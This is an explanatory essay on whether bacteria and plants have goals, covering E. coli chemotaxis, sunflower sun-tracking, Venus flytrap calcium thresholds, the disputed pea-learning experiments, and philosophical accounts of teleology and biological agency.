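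Normal *E. coli* uses three enzymes to break down the sugar galactose. Adler tested one mutant strain in which all three were defective and another that lacked the genes for them. Both swam strongly towards galactose. Their response peaked at a somewhat lower concentration than that of normal bacteria, perhaps because normal bacteria eat the galactose and so change the gradient.

*E. coli* was also not attracted to some chemicals it can use. It can live on glycerol as its only source of carbon and energy, yet tubes of glycerol attracted no more bacteria than tubes with no attractant. The amino acid serine attracted about 194,000 bacteria, but pyruvate, which *E. coli* makes from serine and readily uses for energy, attracted none above the background level. Adding pyruvate to an attractant did not stop the bacteria from coming, so pyruvate was not repelling them. Other mutants were no longer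 drawn to a particular attractant but could still break it down normally.

Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves, using specialised receptors, and estimated that *E. coli* has at least five kinds of receptor. His conclusion may not hold for everything *E. coli* responds to. Berg lists separate systems that detect oxygen and some of the sugars the cell is taking in.

The function of the galactose receptor is presumably to bring the cell to food, because galactose was food for most of the cell's ancestors, but the receptor responds to the molecule itself. Galactose and nourishment normally go together, just as darkness and safety from predators do for plankton. Adler separated them by using mutants that could not use galactose as food, rather than by changing the bacteria's surroundings, and the mutants still swam towards galactose. If some inner state of the cell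 represented nourishment and guided the swimming, one might expect the mutants to become less attracted to galactose after an hour of getting no nourishment from it. The experiment gives no sign that they did, though Adler did not set out to test whether the attraction weakens with experience.

### How well do cells use what they sense?

Natural selection may have made bacteria about as good at tracking attractants as physics allows. Attractant molecules reach a cell at random, so even a perfect detector would sometimes register a chance cluster of arrivals as a rise in concentration. In 1977 Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell calculated the limit this noise places on a cell's accuracy, and argued that bacteria come close to it.

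Mattingly and colleagues found that *E. coli* falls far short of it. They calculated how much information about s the arriving molecules carry. Then they held cells still, changed the level of aspartate in small steps and measured how CheA's activity responded and randomly fluctuated in each cell. In shallow gradients the activity carried at most about 1% of the available information, because noise inside the cell far exceeded the noise from arriving molecules. The share rose to about 10% where the concentration increased by roughly half per millimetre, but mainly because even a poor sensor can detect a strong signal.

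In a gradient about a centimetre long, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits of information a second. At that rate, it takes 100 seconds, or about 90 runs and tumbles, to collect one bit, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) reports that the cells use this information efficiently, climbing the gradient at about two-thirds of the highest speed possible with that much information.

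*Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), a commentary on these results, notes that a cell that used all the information in the arriving molecules would climb only a few times faster. A later paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026), argues that losing information need not make a bacterium bad at finding food, because it doesn't work out which direction the food is in. Noise changes how long it runs, and over many runs these changes cancel.

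Suppose that noise makes each run of the cell in the narrow tube 0.3 seconds too long or too short, with equal probability. Upward runs then last 1.8 or 1.2 seconds and still average 1.5, while downward runs last 1.3 or 0.7 seconds and still average 1, so the cell still drifts at 4 micrometres a second. The amoeba *Dictyostelium*, by contrast, is thought to compare concentrations across its body and set off in the direction that seems best. Noise can send it the wrong way, and experiments show that its accuracy depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

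Endres assumes shallow gradients and a response proportional to the signal, and the argument may fail outside those conditions. It also doesn't explain why the ideal cell is faster at all. Presumably a cell with a cleaner signal could safely react more strongly to the same gradient, whereas a noisy cell that reacted as strongly would keep extending runs in response to noise. If so, losing information does slow *E. coli*, but by less than one would expect from the 1% figure.

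Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why the loss might have persisted under selection. A better sensor might use more energy than its benefits justified, and a sensor that works across a wide range of background concentrations may have to be less sensitive at high ones. Selection may also have favoured staying near a peak once the cell has found it, which is a different task from climbing quickly. A biologist who assumed that *E. coli* evolved to climb gradients as fast as possible would predict its direction correctly but overestimate its speed.

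### What the mechanism lacks

A cell's memory covers about 4 seconds, in which the cell can swim at most 80 micrometres. At the drift speed in Berg's simulation, a cell takes about ten minutes to reach food a millimetre away. For almost all of that journey, it has no record of where it started, and its only information about where the food is comes from the local gradient. If the gradient disappears, the cell can't continue towards the place where the food was, because it hasn't stored that location.

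After a tumble, the cell sets off in a random direction without weighing it against others. The only comparison it makes is between two periods that have already passed. Nothing in the pathway from receptor to motor predicts what would happen if the cell went another way, so the cell has no world model and cannot plan.

The cell also cannot aim for an intermediate target. Suppose a glass barrier stands between a bacterium and a lump of sugar, and the only way round it leads at first through water with less sugar. Some cells would get past by chance, because runs down the gradient still last about a second each and several in a row may point the right way. But no cell would head for the end of the barrier in order to get round it.

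## Plants: growth, thresholds and stored signals

Most plant movements happen through growth, so they take hours. A stem can steer by the difference in light between its two sides, an advantage over *E. coli*, which must compare concentrations over time.

### Bending towards light

A seedling lit from one side bends towards the light, a response called phototropism. *Plant movements* (Matton, Oskam and Pierik, 2026) describes the steps, which botanists have studied mainly in the embryonic stems of seedlings. Proteins called phototropins absorb blue light. The stem scatters and absorbs light, so less reaches the far side, and the phototropins there are less active. According to *Lights, location, action*, this light gradient depends on air spaces between the cells.

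The difference in phototropin activity redirects the proteins that transport auxin, a growth hormone, so more auxin collects on the shaded side. There it switches on pumps that make the cell walls more acidic. The acid helps loosen the walls, and water pressure inside the cells stretches them. The shaded side grows longer than the lit side, so the stem curves towards the light. *Plasma membrane H+-ATPase regulation is required for auxin gradient formation* describes the auxin gradient as necessary and sufficient for the bending. If it is sufficient, a stem with extra auxin on one side should bend even in the dark.

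Phototropism involves feedback, because a stem that has turned to face the light is lit more evenly, which weakens the gradient that made it bend. But *Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers* (Brooks, Atamian and Harmer, 2023) reports that young sunflowers lit from one side with a blue lamp began to straighten after about 10 hours, even though the lamp was still on. Plants whose lamp came on at dawn, or three or six hours later, all began to straighten about 14 hours after dawn. Plants first lit later in the day did not straighten then, which suggests that an internal clock affects the response.

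### How a young sunflower follows the sun

A young sunflower faces east at dawn and west at dusk, and turns back during the night. *Circadian regulation of sunflower heliotropism, floral orientation, and pollinator visits* (Atamian, Creux and colleagues, 2016) reports that the east side of the stem grew faster by day, tipping the top of the plant westward, and the west side grew faster at night. Dwarf mutants that lack a growth hormone barely lengthened and did not track the sun until the researchers gave them the hormone.

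Sunflowers turn back east at night, when there is no sun to follow. They might measure the time since sunset, as an hourglass would, or they might have a circadian clock, which keeps a cycle of about 24 hours by itself. They turned back faster during the 8-hour nights of midsummer than during 12-hour nights in autumn, and in both seasons they faced east just before dawn. An hourglass running at a fixed speed would not produce this. When plants were moved from the field to a chamber with constant overhead light, they kept swinging east and west for several days, though the swings got smaller. In another chamber, four lamps imitated the sun's path. The plants followed the lamps when the cycle lasted 24 hours, but their night-time movements became erratic when it lasted 30 hours.

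The circadian clock can't be the whole explanation. Brooks and colleagues found that the main clock genes keep the same rhythm on both sides of the stem, so something else must make the two sides grow at different times. Plants under constant overhead light still swing east and west, so the stem presumably retains some difference between its sides. The daytime movement is also not just a larger version of the seedling's response to light. Most of the genes that respond quickly when a sunflower bends towards a blue lamp differed little in activity between the two sides of plants tracking the sun. Plants in the field also kept tracking the sun when most of the blue light, or most of the red and far-red light, was removed.

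Atamian and colleagues also turned potted sunflowers through 180 degrees every evening, so that they faced east at nightfall. The plants still made their usual night-time movement, so they faced west in the morning, away from the rising sun. They had 7.5% less dry mass and 11% less leaf area than plants the team had turned through a full circle. Tracking therefore helps sunflowers grow, and catching light is probably its function. But a rhythm in the stem drives the night-time movement, and turning the plants stopped that rhythm from matching the sun's position as it normally does.

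Mature sunflowers stop tracking the sun and stay facing east. Atamian and colleagues propose that the westward swing dies out first because growth slows with age and the stem responds more strongly to light in the morning than in the afternoon. Facing east also attracts pollinators, although nothing in the proposed mechanism responds to insects. East-facing flower heads warm up earlier, and in the early morning they received five times as many visits from pollinators as heads that the team had turned to face west. Warming the west-facing heads with heaters brought more insects, but still fewer than the east-facing heads received.

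### What the Venus flytrap stores

The Venus flytrap, *Dionaea muscipula*, catches insects between two hinged lobes that carry touch-sensitive hairs. Bending a hair sends an electrical pulse, called an action potential, across the trap. One pulse has no visible effect, but a second soon afterwards makes the trap snap shut. *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials* (Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues, 2016) gives the time limit for the second pulse as 15 to 20 seconds in one passage and about 30 seconds in another, and later accounts use 30 seconds.

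When Böhm and colleagues let traps catch crickets, the struggling insects set off an average of 63 pulses in the first hour. They then imitated an insect by bending the hairs by hand, twice in quick succession to close the trap and then once a minute. Four hours after the first pulse, they measured the activity of several genes.

| Pulses | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | The trap stays open |
| 2 | The trap closes, and a gene in the pathway of the touch hormone jasmonate becomes up to 5.5 times as active |
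| 3 | Calcium rises in the gland cells, as earlier work had found |
| About 5 | Genes for digestive enzymes become significantly more active |
| 5 to 60 | A gene for taking up sodium from the prey becomes up to 60 times as active |

When the team blocked the hormone pathway, even 60 pulses did not turn on the digestive genes, and the traps reopened. The hormone is therefore necessary for the insect's struggling to trigger digestion.

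Whether the trap closes depends on the number of pulses rather than touches. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* reports that one touch can close a trap, because bending a hair at a moderate speed can set off two pulses.

The trap closes when calcium in its cells builds up past a threshold, so even "counting" may be the wrong word for what it does. Dieter Hodick and Andreas Sievers suggested in 1988 that the trap's memory lay in calcium, but they could not measure calcium without damaging the cells (National Institute for Basic Biology, 2020). Hiraku Suda, Mitsuyasu Hasebe and colleagues later engineered flytraps to make a protein that glows when calcium rises. *How the Venus Flytrap Counts* (University of Würzburg, 2020) explains that each pulse raises calcium, which peaks within seconds and has mostly gone after a minute. If a second pulse arrives in time, its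 calcium adds to what remains from the first, and the total crosses the threshold.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a time limit. Suppose each pulse adds 1 unit of calcium, half of what is present disappears every 15 seconds, and the trap closes at 1.25 units. If the second pulse comes t seconds after the first, the level just afterwards is

1 + 2^(−t/15)

This reaches 1.25 only if t is 30 seconds or less. If three pulses come 32 seconds apart, the level is about 1.23 after the second and 1.28 after the third, so the trap closes. A device that counted pulses in a 30-second window would have stayed open, because no two pulses came within 30 seconds of each other.

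In a related experiment described in the Würzburg account, a second pulse came too late to close the trap, but a third soon afterwards closed it. A counter could produce the same result, since the last two pulses were close together. The calcium measurements are better evidence, because the level stayed below the threshold after the late pulse and crossed it after the next. *The power of ionic movements in plants* (Hedrich and Kreuzer, 2025) describes a mutant flytrap that also supports the calcium explanation. It fires normal electrical pulses but does not snap shut after two of them, apparently because it cannot respond properly to the calcium signal.

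The later steps probably need a longer memory. Böhm and colleagues spaced the pulses after the second a minute apart, and most of the calcium from one pulse should have gone before the next. The hormone or its products might accumulate instead, but the Würzburg researchers left open whether calcium also accounts for the count to five.

### Do peas learn by association?

A flytrap's calcium records that something touched it recently, but the response to touch is inherited. To learn by association, the plant would have to acquire a response to a previously neutral stimulus, as Pavlov's dogs did.

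Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported that pea seedlings can learn to associate one signal with another. They grew 45 seedlings in the dark, each at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew from one arm and a blue light came on an hour later. For some seedlings the light came from the same arm as the fan, and for the others it came from the opposite arm. The researchers varied which arm was lit, so that only the fan predicted where the light would be. On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, 26 got the fan without the light and 19 got neither.

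All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last been. For the other 26, the team placed the fan so that it predicted light in the opposite arm. 62% of the seedlings trained with the fan and light together grew towards the fan, and 69% of those trained with the fan and light apart grew away from it. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that the plants had learned what the fan predicted. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, most of those trained and tested during their internal daytime grew towards the fan, but those trained at other times did not.

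The percentages from the first experiment correspond to 8 and 9 seedlings out of 13, or 17 out of 26 in total. If all 26 had grown in random directions, there would have been about an 8% chance of at least 17 growing in the predicted direction. The evidence for learning in that experiment therefore comes mostly from the contrast with the undisturbed seedlings, which all followed the last light. But that contrast could also mean that the fan merely disrupted the other seedlings' growth towards the light.

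Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more seedlings and an observer who did not know how each had been treated. Among seedlings trained with fan and light together, Markel compared 61 that got the fan on the last day with 60 that did not. Among those trained with fan and light apart, the comparison was between 42 that got the fan and 40 that did not. These totals exclude the roughly 40% of seedlings that grew too fast or too slowly to score. Neither comparison showed a significant difference. The undisturbed seedlings tended only slightly to follow the last light.

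Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (the original team) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that this last result made the test unsuitable, just as a dog that did not reliably salivate at food would be a poor subject for Pavlov's experiment. They suggested that stray light had reached Markel's seedlings, which stood closer together in a smaller chamber.

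Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, agreed that the weak response made learning harder to detect, but thought the response in the original experiment was the surprising one. Phototropism experiments usually last at least 3 hours, and *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of cabbage, has barely begun to bend after one. The seedlings in the maze had only an hour of light at a time, mostly from above, and had earlier been lit from the other side. Markel also compared images of the two set-ups and concluded that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in background light.

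Markel's experiment casts doubt on the original result, which relied on undisturbed seedlings always following the last light, but it doesn't show that peas cannot learn. Other evidence for associative learning in plants is also weak. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier experiments, most of them from the 1960s, which found mixed results and no successful replication of the positive ones. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a more recent review, still presents the 2016 experiment as a demonstration of learning.

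### The dispute over plant intelligence

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas has long defended a broad definition of intelligence, as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime. Sunflowers and flytraps meet it easily, and bacteria probably do too. In *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems*, Trewavas argues that plants may also have a functional equivalent of a brain, though not an anatomical one. The article cites J. C. Bose, who in the 1920s reported electrical pulses travelling at 12 to 40 centimetres a second through the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar. Bose called the phloem the plant's nerve.

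In *Are Plants Cognitive?* (2019), the philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo replied to Fred Adams, who held that plants respond to the here and now in a fixed way. They argued that plants anticipate, learn and make decisions, and are therefore literally cognitive, even without a brain. The sunflower's return to the east before dawn is a good counterexample to Adams's claim that plants respond to the here and now. It is weaker evidence against his claim that their responses are fixed, given the plants that ended up facing west.

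Lincoln Taiz, Jon Mallatt and other critics direct much of their argument at the stronger claim that plants are conscious. According to *Plant emotion revisited*, they reply that goal-directed behaviour cannot by itself be evidence of consciousness, because all organisms show it, and that electrical signals work differently in plants and animals. They also deny that Pavlovian learning would prove that plants are conscious. In *Plant intelligence dux*, Trewavas accuses Taiz and the historian Sharon Kingsland of exaggeration and error, including in how they read early botanists who wrote of a faint consciousness in plants.

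A more concrete disagreement is whether plants' sensitivity to anaesthetics is evidence that they are conscious. *The CBC theory and its entailments*, which holds that plants are conscious and sentient, counts it as part of the evidence. *Anesthetics and plants* replies that these drugs affect many processes unrelated to nerves. Later experiments support this reply, since the effects they found can be explained without a loss of consciousness. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* reports that ether stops seedlings from bending toward light by disrupting the movement of auxin. According to Hedrich and Kreuzer, touching a hair of a flytrap under ether still raises calcium in the hair, but the signal does not spread to the rest of the trap, probably because ether affects a particular calcium channel.

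*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* concludes that the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to interpret it. This is true of electrical signals, which both sides accept, but with the peas they disagree about whether the effect exists.

### Does any of this need a represented outcome?

A seedling can bend toward light using only the current difference in light across its stem. A sunflower turning east in the dark needs stored information, because nothing outside it indicates where the sun will rise. Its internal clock could be said to predict dawn, but the clock runs the same way whichever direction the plant faces, so it doesn't predict the results of different movements, as a world model would.

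The flytrap's stored information is about the past. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* describes the plant's inputs as strings of zeros and ones, as in automata theory, the mathematics of machines that move between internal states according to fixed rules. Such a machine can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before, even if none of its states represents a meal.

Researchers have closed flytraps in several ways that involve no prey. Böhm and colleagues sprayed empty, open traps with the active form of jasmonate, and the traps slowly closed and began to secrete digestive fluid. Hedrich and Kreuzer report that rapid heating sets off one pulse at 37°C and another at 55°C, and the trap then shuts. Closing may therefore have a second function, protecting the hairs from wildfires. *Thermal petiole wounding triggers trap closure in Dionaea muscipula* (Bergstrom and Helfrich,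 2026) reports that touching the leaf stalk with a hot soldering iron also closes the trap. This response is harder to explain as a benefit to the plant.

When a trap closes on nothing after two pulses, the known mechanism explains why it reopens, since the hormone pathway never gets as far as digestion without further pulses. This explanation is simpler than treating the reopening as the correction of a mistake, because it doesn't require the plant to compare an empty trap with the full one it was trying to achieve.

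Even if peas learn, the fan might come to direct their growth as light does, without any inner state that represents future light. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to make light less valuable to the seedlings after training and then test whether they still followed the fan. Neither Gagliano and colleagues nor Markel did this in their experiments.

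## Do bacteria and plants have real goals?

Bacteria swim towards food and seedlings bend towards light, but no experiment has yet shown that either needs an inner state that represents the outcome to do this. Some philosophers conclude that such organisms only seem to have goals. Others deny that having a goal requires such a state, and look for the goal in the organism's behaviour, its genes, its surroundings or the way it keeps itself alive.

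Five cases help compare these views. A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C. A homing torpedo steers towards a ship by its noise. *E. coli* swims towards higher concentrations of an attractant. A salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. Most people would say the marble has no goal and the salmon has one it can't reach, so anyone who disagrees needs a good reason.

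### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which explained purpose by negative feedback, where signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way. They held that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself but that a clock is not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

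The thermostat and the bacterium also qualify, but the salmon is a problem for the feedback account. Lee and McShea recount an objection that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but objects that don't exist can't have sent signals to correct the searchers' course. Likewise, a salmon gets no signals from a stream that has dried up. A defender of the feedback account could answer that the salmon still gets feedback from currents and smells along its route. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the salmon's goal is the stream and not the currents and smells.

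The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked instead at how a system's parts work together. He required plasticity, meaning that the system can reach its goal from various starting points and by various paths, and persistence, meaning that internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. His example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90%.

The marble seems to pass this test too. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and if someone flicks it away, it rolls back. Near the bottom, the force on it is roughly

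F = −kx

where x is its distance from the lowest point and k is a constant. A controller that heats or cools a room in proportion to its error follows the same equation, with F as the heating and x as the gap between the room's temperature and 20°C.

Nagel therefore added a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. It requires, roughly, that the quantities involved can vary independently. The marble's position in the bowl fixes the force on it by physical law. A room's temperature doesn't fix the state of the heater by physical law, since a heater with a broken thermostat can run in a hot room. A critic might reply that a *working* thermostat does fix the heater's state, and that the force on the marble would also change if someone reshaped the bowl. As Lee and McShea present his view, Nagel's answer is that a goal-directed system has several internal parts that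 respond to one another, and the marble has no such parts.

Even if that answer excludes the marble, it doesn't help with the salmon. Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that Nagel's definition requires a system to be able to find some combination of adjustments that achieves the goal. No adjustment will get the salmon to a stream that no longer flows. Nagel could ask what the salmon would do if the stream were still flowing. Okasha grants that such hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it is better to look inside the system, because behaviour alone is consistent with too many goals. For example, the salmon's journey is equally good evidence that it aims to reach the stream, to find a certain smell or to spawn.

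Lee and McShea put the search for a definition aside and measured persistence and plasticity. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share that would go towards the goal by chance. They used recordings of *E. coli* in a channel with a gradient of an attractant that the cells cannot digest, and noted each cell's position every half-second. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient. By chance half of them would have, so

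P = (0.5227 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.045

So about 523 out of 1,000 moves went in the right direction. Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. Within about 10 centimetres of the source, the person's persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48.

Lee and McShea measured plasticity as 1 divided by the path length that each extra unit of starting distance adds, so something that heads straight for its goal scores 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the finishing line was drawn, and the person scored 0.18. Lee and McShea draw little from this comparison because the two set-ups were so different. The bacteria's scores may also be too high, since they leave out every cell that failed to reach the line. Still, the results suggest that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, in which case goal-directedness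 may be a mixture of several properties.

If the bowl were full of honey, the marble would slide straight to the bottom and score 1 on both measures, far above the bacteria, but that score alone would not make the bottom its goal.

### Mayr's inner program

Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed because a program starts it and encodes its end. Feedback, in his view, only makes the process more precise. This accounts for the salmon, whose program exists whether or not the stream does, and excludes the marble, which has no program. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, note that Mayr extended the idea to machines that people have programmed, so he could accept the torpedo and probably the thermostat. He even wanted to include clocks, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had left out.

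Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed too, yet it doesn't seem to aim at anything. He also argued that we judge whether a process has a goal by watching it, so we can't be relying on a hidden program. Okasha finds the second objection weak because it confuses how we recognise something with what makes it what it is. People could recognise gold, for example, long before anyone knew about its atoms.

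A more serious problem is that genomes don't behave much like programs. Which genes a cell uses often depends on signals from its surroundings, so the genome reacts to events at least as much as it directs them. Mayr tried to allow for this by distinguishing "closed" programs, which are fixed, from "open" ones, which experience can modify. Okasha replies that even an open program is supposed to start the process, which is hard to reconcile with genes that need outside signals to become active.

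Chemotaxis fits Mayr's view badly for another reason. A rise in attractant prolongs a run within about a second, through proteins the cell has already made, so no gene has to switch on. The cell's DNA specifies the parts of the steering mechanism, much as an engineer's drawing specifies the parts of a thermostat. Mayr might answer that the mechanism steers towards food because natural selection shaped the DNA behind it, but that explanation of the mechanism's function doesn't need the idea of a program.

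### Guidance by external fields

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, raise a further difficulty for genetic programs. The genes inside an embryo's cell contain no information about where in the embryo that cell is. In a fruit fly embryo, cells get this information from gradients of messenger RNA that stretch across the whole embryo. The concentration at each point guides how the body divides into segments and where the head forms.

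McShea and Babcock think all goal-directed systems work in a similar way. In their *field theory*, a field is a physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and can influence it at any point inside. The sound around a ship is a field for the torpedo, and the gradient of attractant is one for the bacterium. Because the field is present all along the route, it can guide something that starts anywhere within it or strays off course. A dung beetle, for example, uses the Milky Way to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, which makes other beetles less likely to steal it.

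According to Babcock and McShea, guidance always comes from outside the organism. They are right that without the gradient, nothing inside a bacterium would indicate which direction leads to food. But the cell's response to the gradient also depends on its internal mechanism. Some of Adler's mutants had lost their attraction to a particular chemical and ignored a gradient that normal cells climbed. Babcock and McShea agree that the internal mechanism is crucial, but they reserve the word "guidance" for external fields such as the gradient. Since the swimming depends on both, it is hard to see why only the gradient should count as directing it.

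McShea and Babcock also use the sunflower as an example, arguing that its internal mechanisms contain no information about where the sun is. That may be right during the day, but at night the plant turns back towards the east without light to guide it.

Field theorists could reply that fields can also exist inside an organism. Thyroid hormones, for example, spread through the whole body and act on the heart, the liver and other organs. Babcock and McShea call behaviour *autonomous* when it arises from such internal fields, and they build on the idea in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024). Perhaps auxin or some other substance plays this role in the sunflower's stem at night. But if internal fields count, "external" only means external to the part that the field acts on, and field theory becomes harder to distinguish from the views that locate goals inside the organism.

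The torpedo fits field theory best. The thermostat fits less well, because the air supplies the room's temperature but the 20°C setting is in the device. Fields along the route may guide the salmon, but none of them marks the dry stream as its destination. Field theory also seems to count the marble as goal-directed, since Babcock and McShea list gravity among their fields and accept that purely physical systems can be goal-directed. They would have to say that the marble differs from the bacterium only in degree or complexity, which some readers will take as a reason to reject the theory.

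### Self-maintenance

A torpedo blows itself up when it reaches its target. This benefits only the people who launched it, which is a natural reason to say that the goal was theirs. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and other theorists have developed this idea into an account of organisms. Barandiaran and Rama explain in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that an organism, unlike a rock or a car, must keep using energy to hold its structure together and makes its own parts.

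In such a system, things can go well or badly without reference to a designer. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on that pumping for its upkeep, as the heart depends on the rest of the body. This definition refers to how the body works now, unlike the historical one. On this view, according to *Interrogating artificial agency*, an organism's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it.

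So the marble, the thermostat and the torpedo have no goals of their own. The bacterium is a less clear case. Barandiaran and Rama set three conditions for goal-directed behaviour. The action must begin in relation to a goal, and it must adjust to disturbances or give way to another strategy. It must also end sensibly, with the animal either registering success and moving on or giving up, unless it has reason to keep trying. These conditions are meant for animals whose nervous systems link many habits. *E. coli* adjusts to disturbances, but no concentration is high enough to make it stop climbing, and nothing in its known pathway amounts to giving up. By this stricter standard, its swimming has a function for the cell but probably not a goal.

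One objection is that whirlpools and convection cells (rolling currents that form in a heated liquid) maintain themselves for a time too. Barandiaran and Rama answer that living systems also produce their own components and separate themselves from their surroundings, for instance with a membrane. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute how sharp this difference is.

Reproduction is a bigger difficulty for the view that an organism's own goals are the ones that keep it in existence. Most Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water and die soon after they spawn, so the journey home shortens their lives. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, describe a similar case in the small marsupial *Antechinus*. Its males mate so frantically that they suffer anaemia and internal bleeding and die shortly after the breeding season, while males that researchers kept from mating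 lived longer. On this view, neither the salmon's spawning nor the marsupial's mating seems to be one of the animal's own goals.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, avoid this difficulty by including reproduction in their test. They imagine moving a biological entity to another place in its normal environment. If it could maintain itself and reproduce there for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. A bacterium passes, as do most plants and animals and many insect colonies. Beekeepers, for example, routinely move whole hives. A human gene fails because the cell will copy it only if it sits in the right kind of place in the genome, and a heart fails because it needs a surgeon to reconnect it. In these cases, any goal belongs to the larger system.

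Bourrat and Barron find, surprisingly, that certain retrotransposons pass the test. These are stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome, and the ones that pass carry the genes for the special proteins they need. Phage lambda would probably pass for a similar reason, since a particle dropped at random among suitable bacteria can multiply even though it can't steer towards them. The result also depends on which environment counts as normal, a choice Bourrat and Barron admit is partly arbitrary. They deliberately made the test easy to pass, and say only that an entity that passes is a *candidate*.

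Adler's galactose mutants, which swam towards a sugar they couldn't use, show where the historical and self-maintenance accounts differ. On the historical account, the attraction still has the function of bringing the cell to food, but fails to perform it in the mutants. A defender of self-maintenance can't appeal to evolutionary history, so the best reply is probably that climbing gradients generally keeps the cell fed and galactose is an exception. But then the cell's goal is food in general, although its receptors respond to particular molecules.

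### The dispute over biological agency

Several biologists and philosophers have argued that every organism is an agent. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) write, "There is no life without agency." They count an organism's basic life processes as agency, as well as its behaviour.

In *Natural Agency* (2017), the philosopher Fermín Fulda argued that bacteria are agents in the modest sense that they respond to the opportunities and obstacles around them. Fulda rejected the assumption that agency requires cognition, because it forces a choice between treating bacteria as mere automata and crediting them with minds. In Fulda's view, bacteria adapt too well to their circumstances to be automata, but they can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers do.

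DiFrisco and Gawne criticised this movement in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other depends on mental representations of goals, which only some animals have. They think that once biologists have accounted for both, yeast, ferns and mammals have nothing else in common that "agency" could explain. They add that persistence and plasticity are not enough for a goal. Multicellular organisms tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but it would be odd to call death their goal.

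They also argue that agency adds nothing to explanations of particular processes. A wound heals through signals between cells, and selection has tuned those signals. Saying that the body heals because it is an agent with the goal of healing gives no way to predict when healing will fail. *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose runs low. Calling it "a system with two stable states" describes this switch as well as calling it a decision does, and connects it to models that researchers can test.

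Some supporters of agency argue that, since evolution is gradual, bacteria must have a little of whatever humans have. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but it doesn't follow that those dinosaurs could fly a little.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Philip Ball replies that agency is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival to the usual explanations. Photosynthesis is a real process even though it consists entirely of molecular events, and Ball thinks agency is real in the same way. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it can't explain why a particular hare turned left. Explaining that requires studying how the hare combines information about the ground, its pursuer and its own tiredness.

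The point about the hare is good, but less persuasive for simpler organisms. Ball says that a phage pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare, only with simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But a phage particle drifts until it bumps into a cell, so there is no pursuit to explain. *E. coli* does steer, but researchers already explain its steering by receptors, methyl tags and motors, and the word "agency" has so far added little to that explanation. The same doubt applies to Fulda's middle position. If responding to opportunities means having feedback mechanisms shaped by selection, DiFrisco and Gawne can accept that bacteria do this without seeing a need for a new concept.

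Bourrat and Barron argue that goal language can be useful even for things that aren't candidates for having goals. The heart fails their test, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is a useful summary of an explanation that could fill a book. Such language can also suggest hypotheses, but it can mislead. Biologists once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

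### Projection, and an inner state that represents the end

The table below applies each account to the five cases. The last row gives Okasha's proposal that a goal requires an inner state representing the end. Some entries follow from an account's terms, though its defenders have not discussed the case.

| What makes something a goal | Marble | Thermostat | Torpedo | Bacterium | Salmon with a dry stream |
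|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the goal | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No signal from the goal |
| Nagel's conditions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| An inner program | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance by a field | Apparently | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
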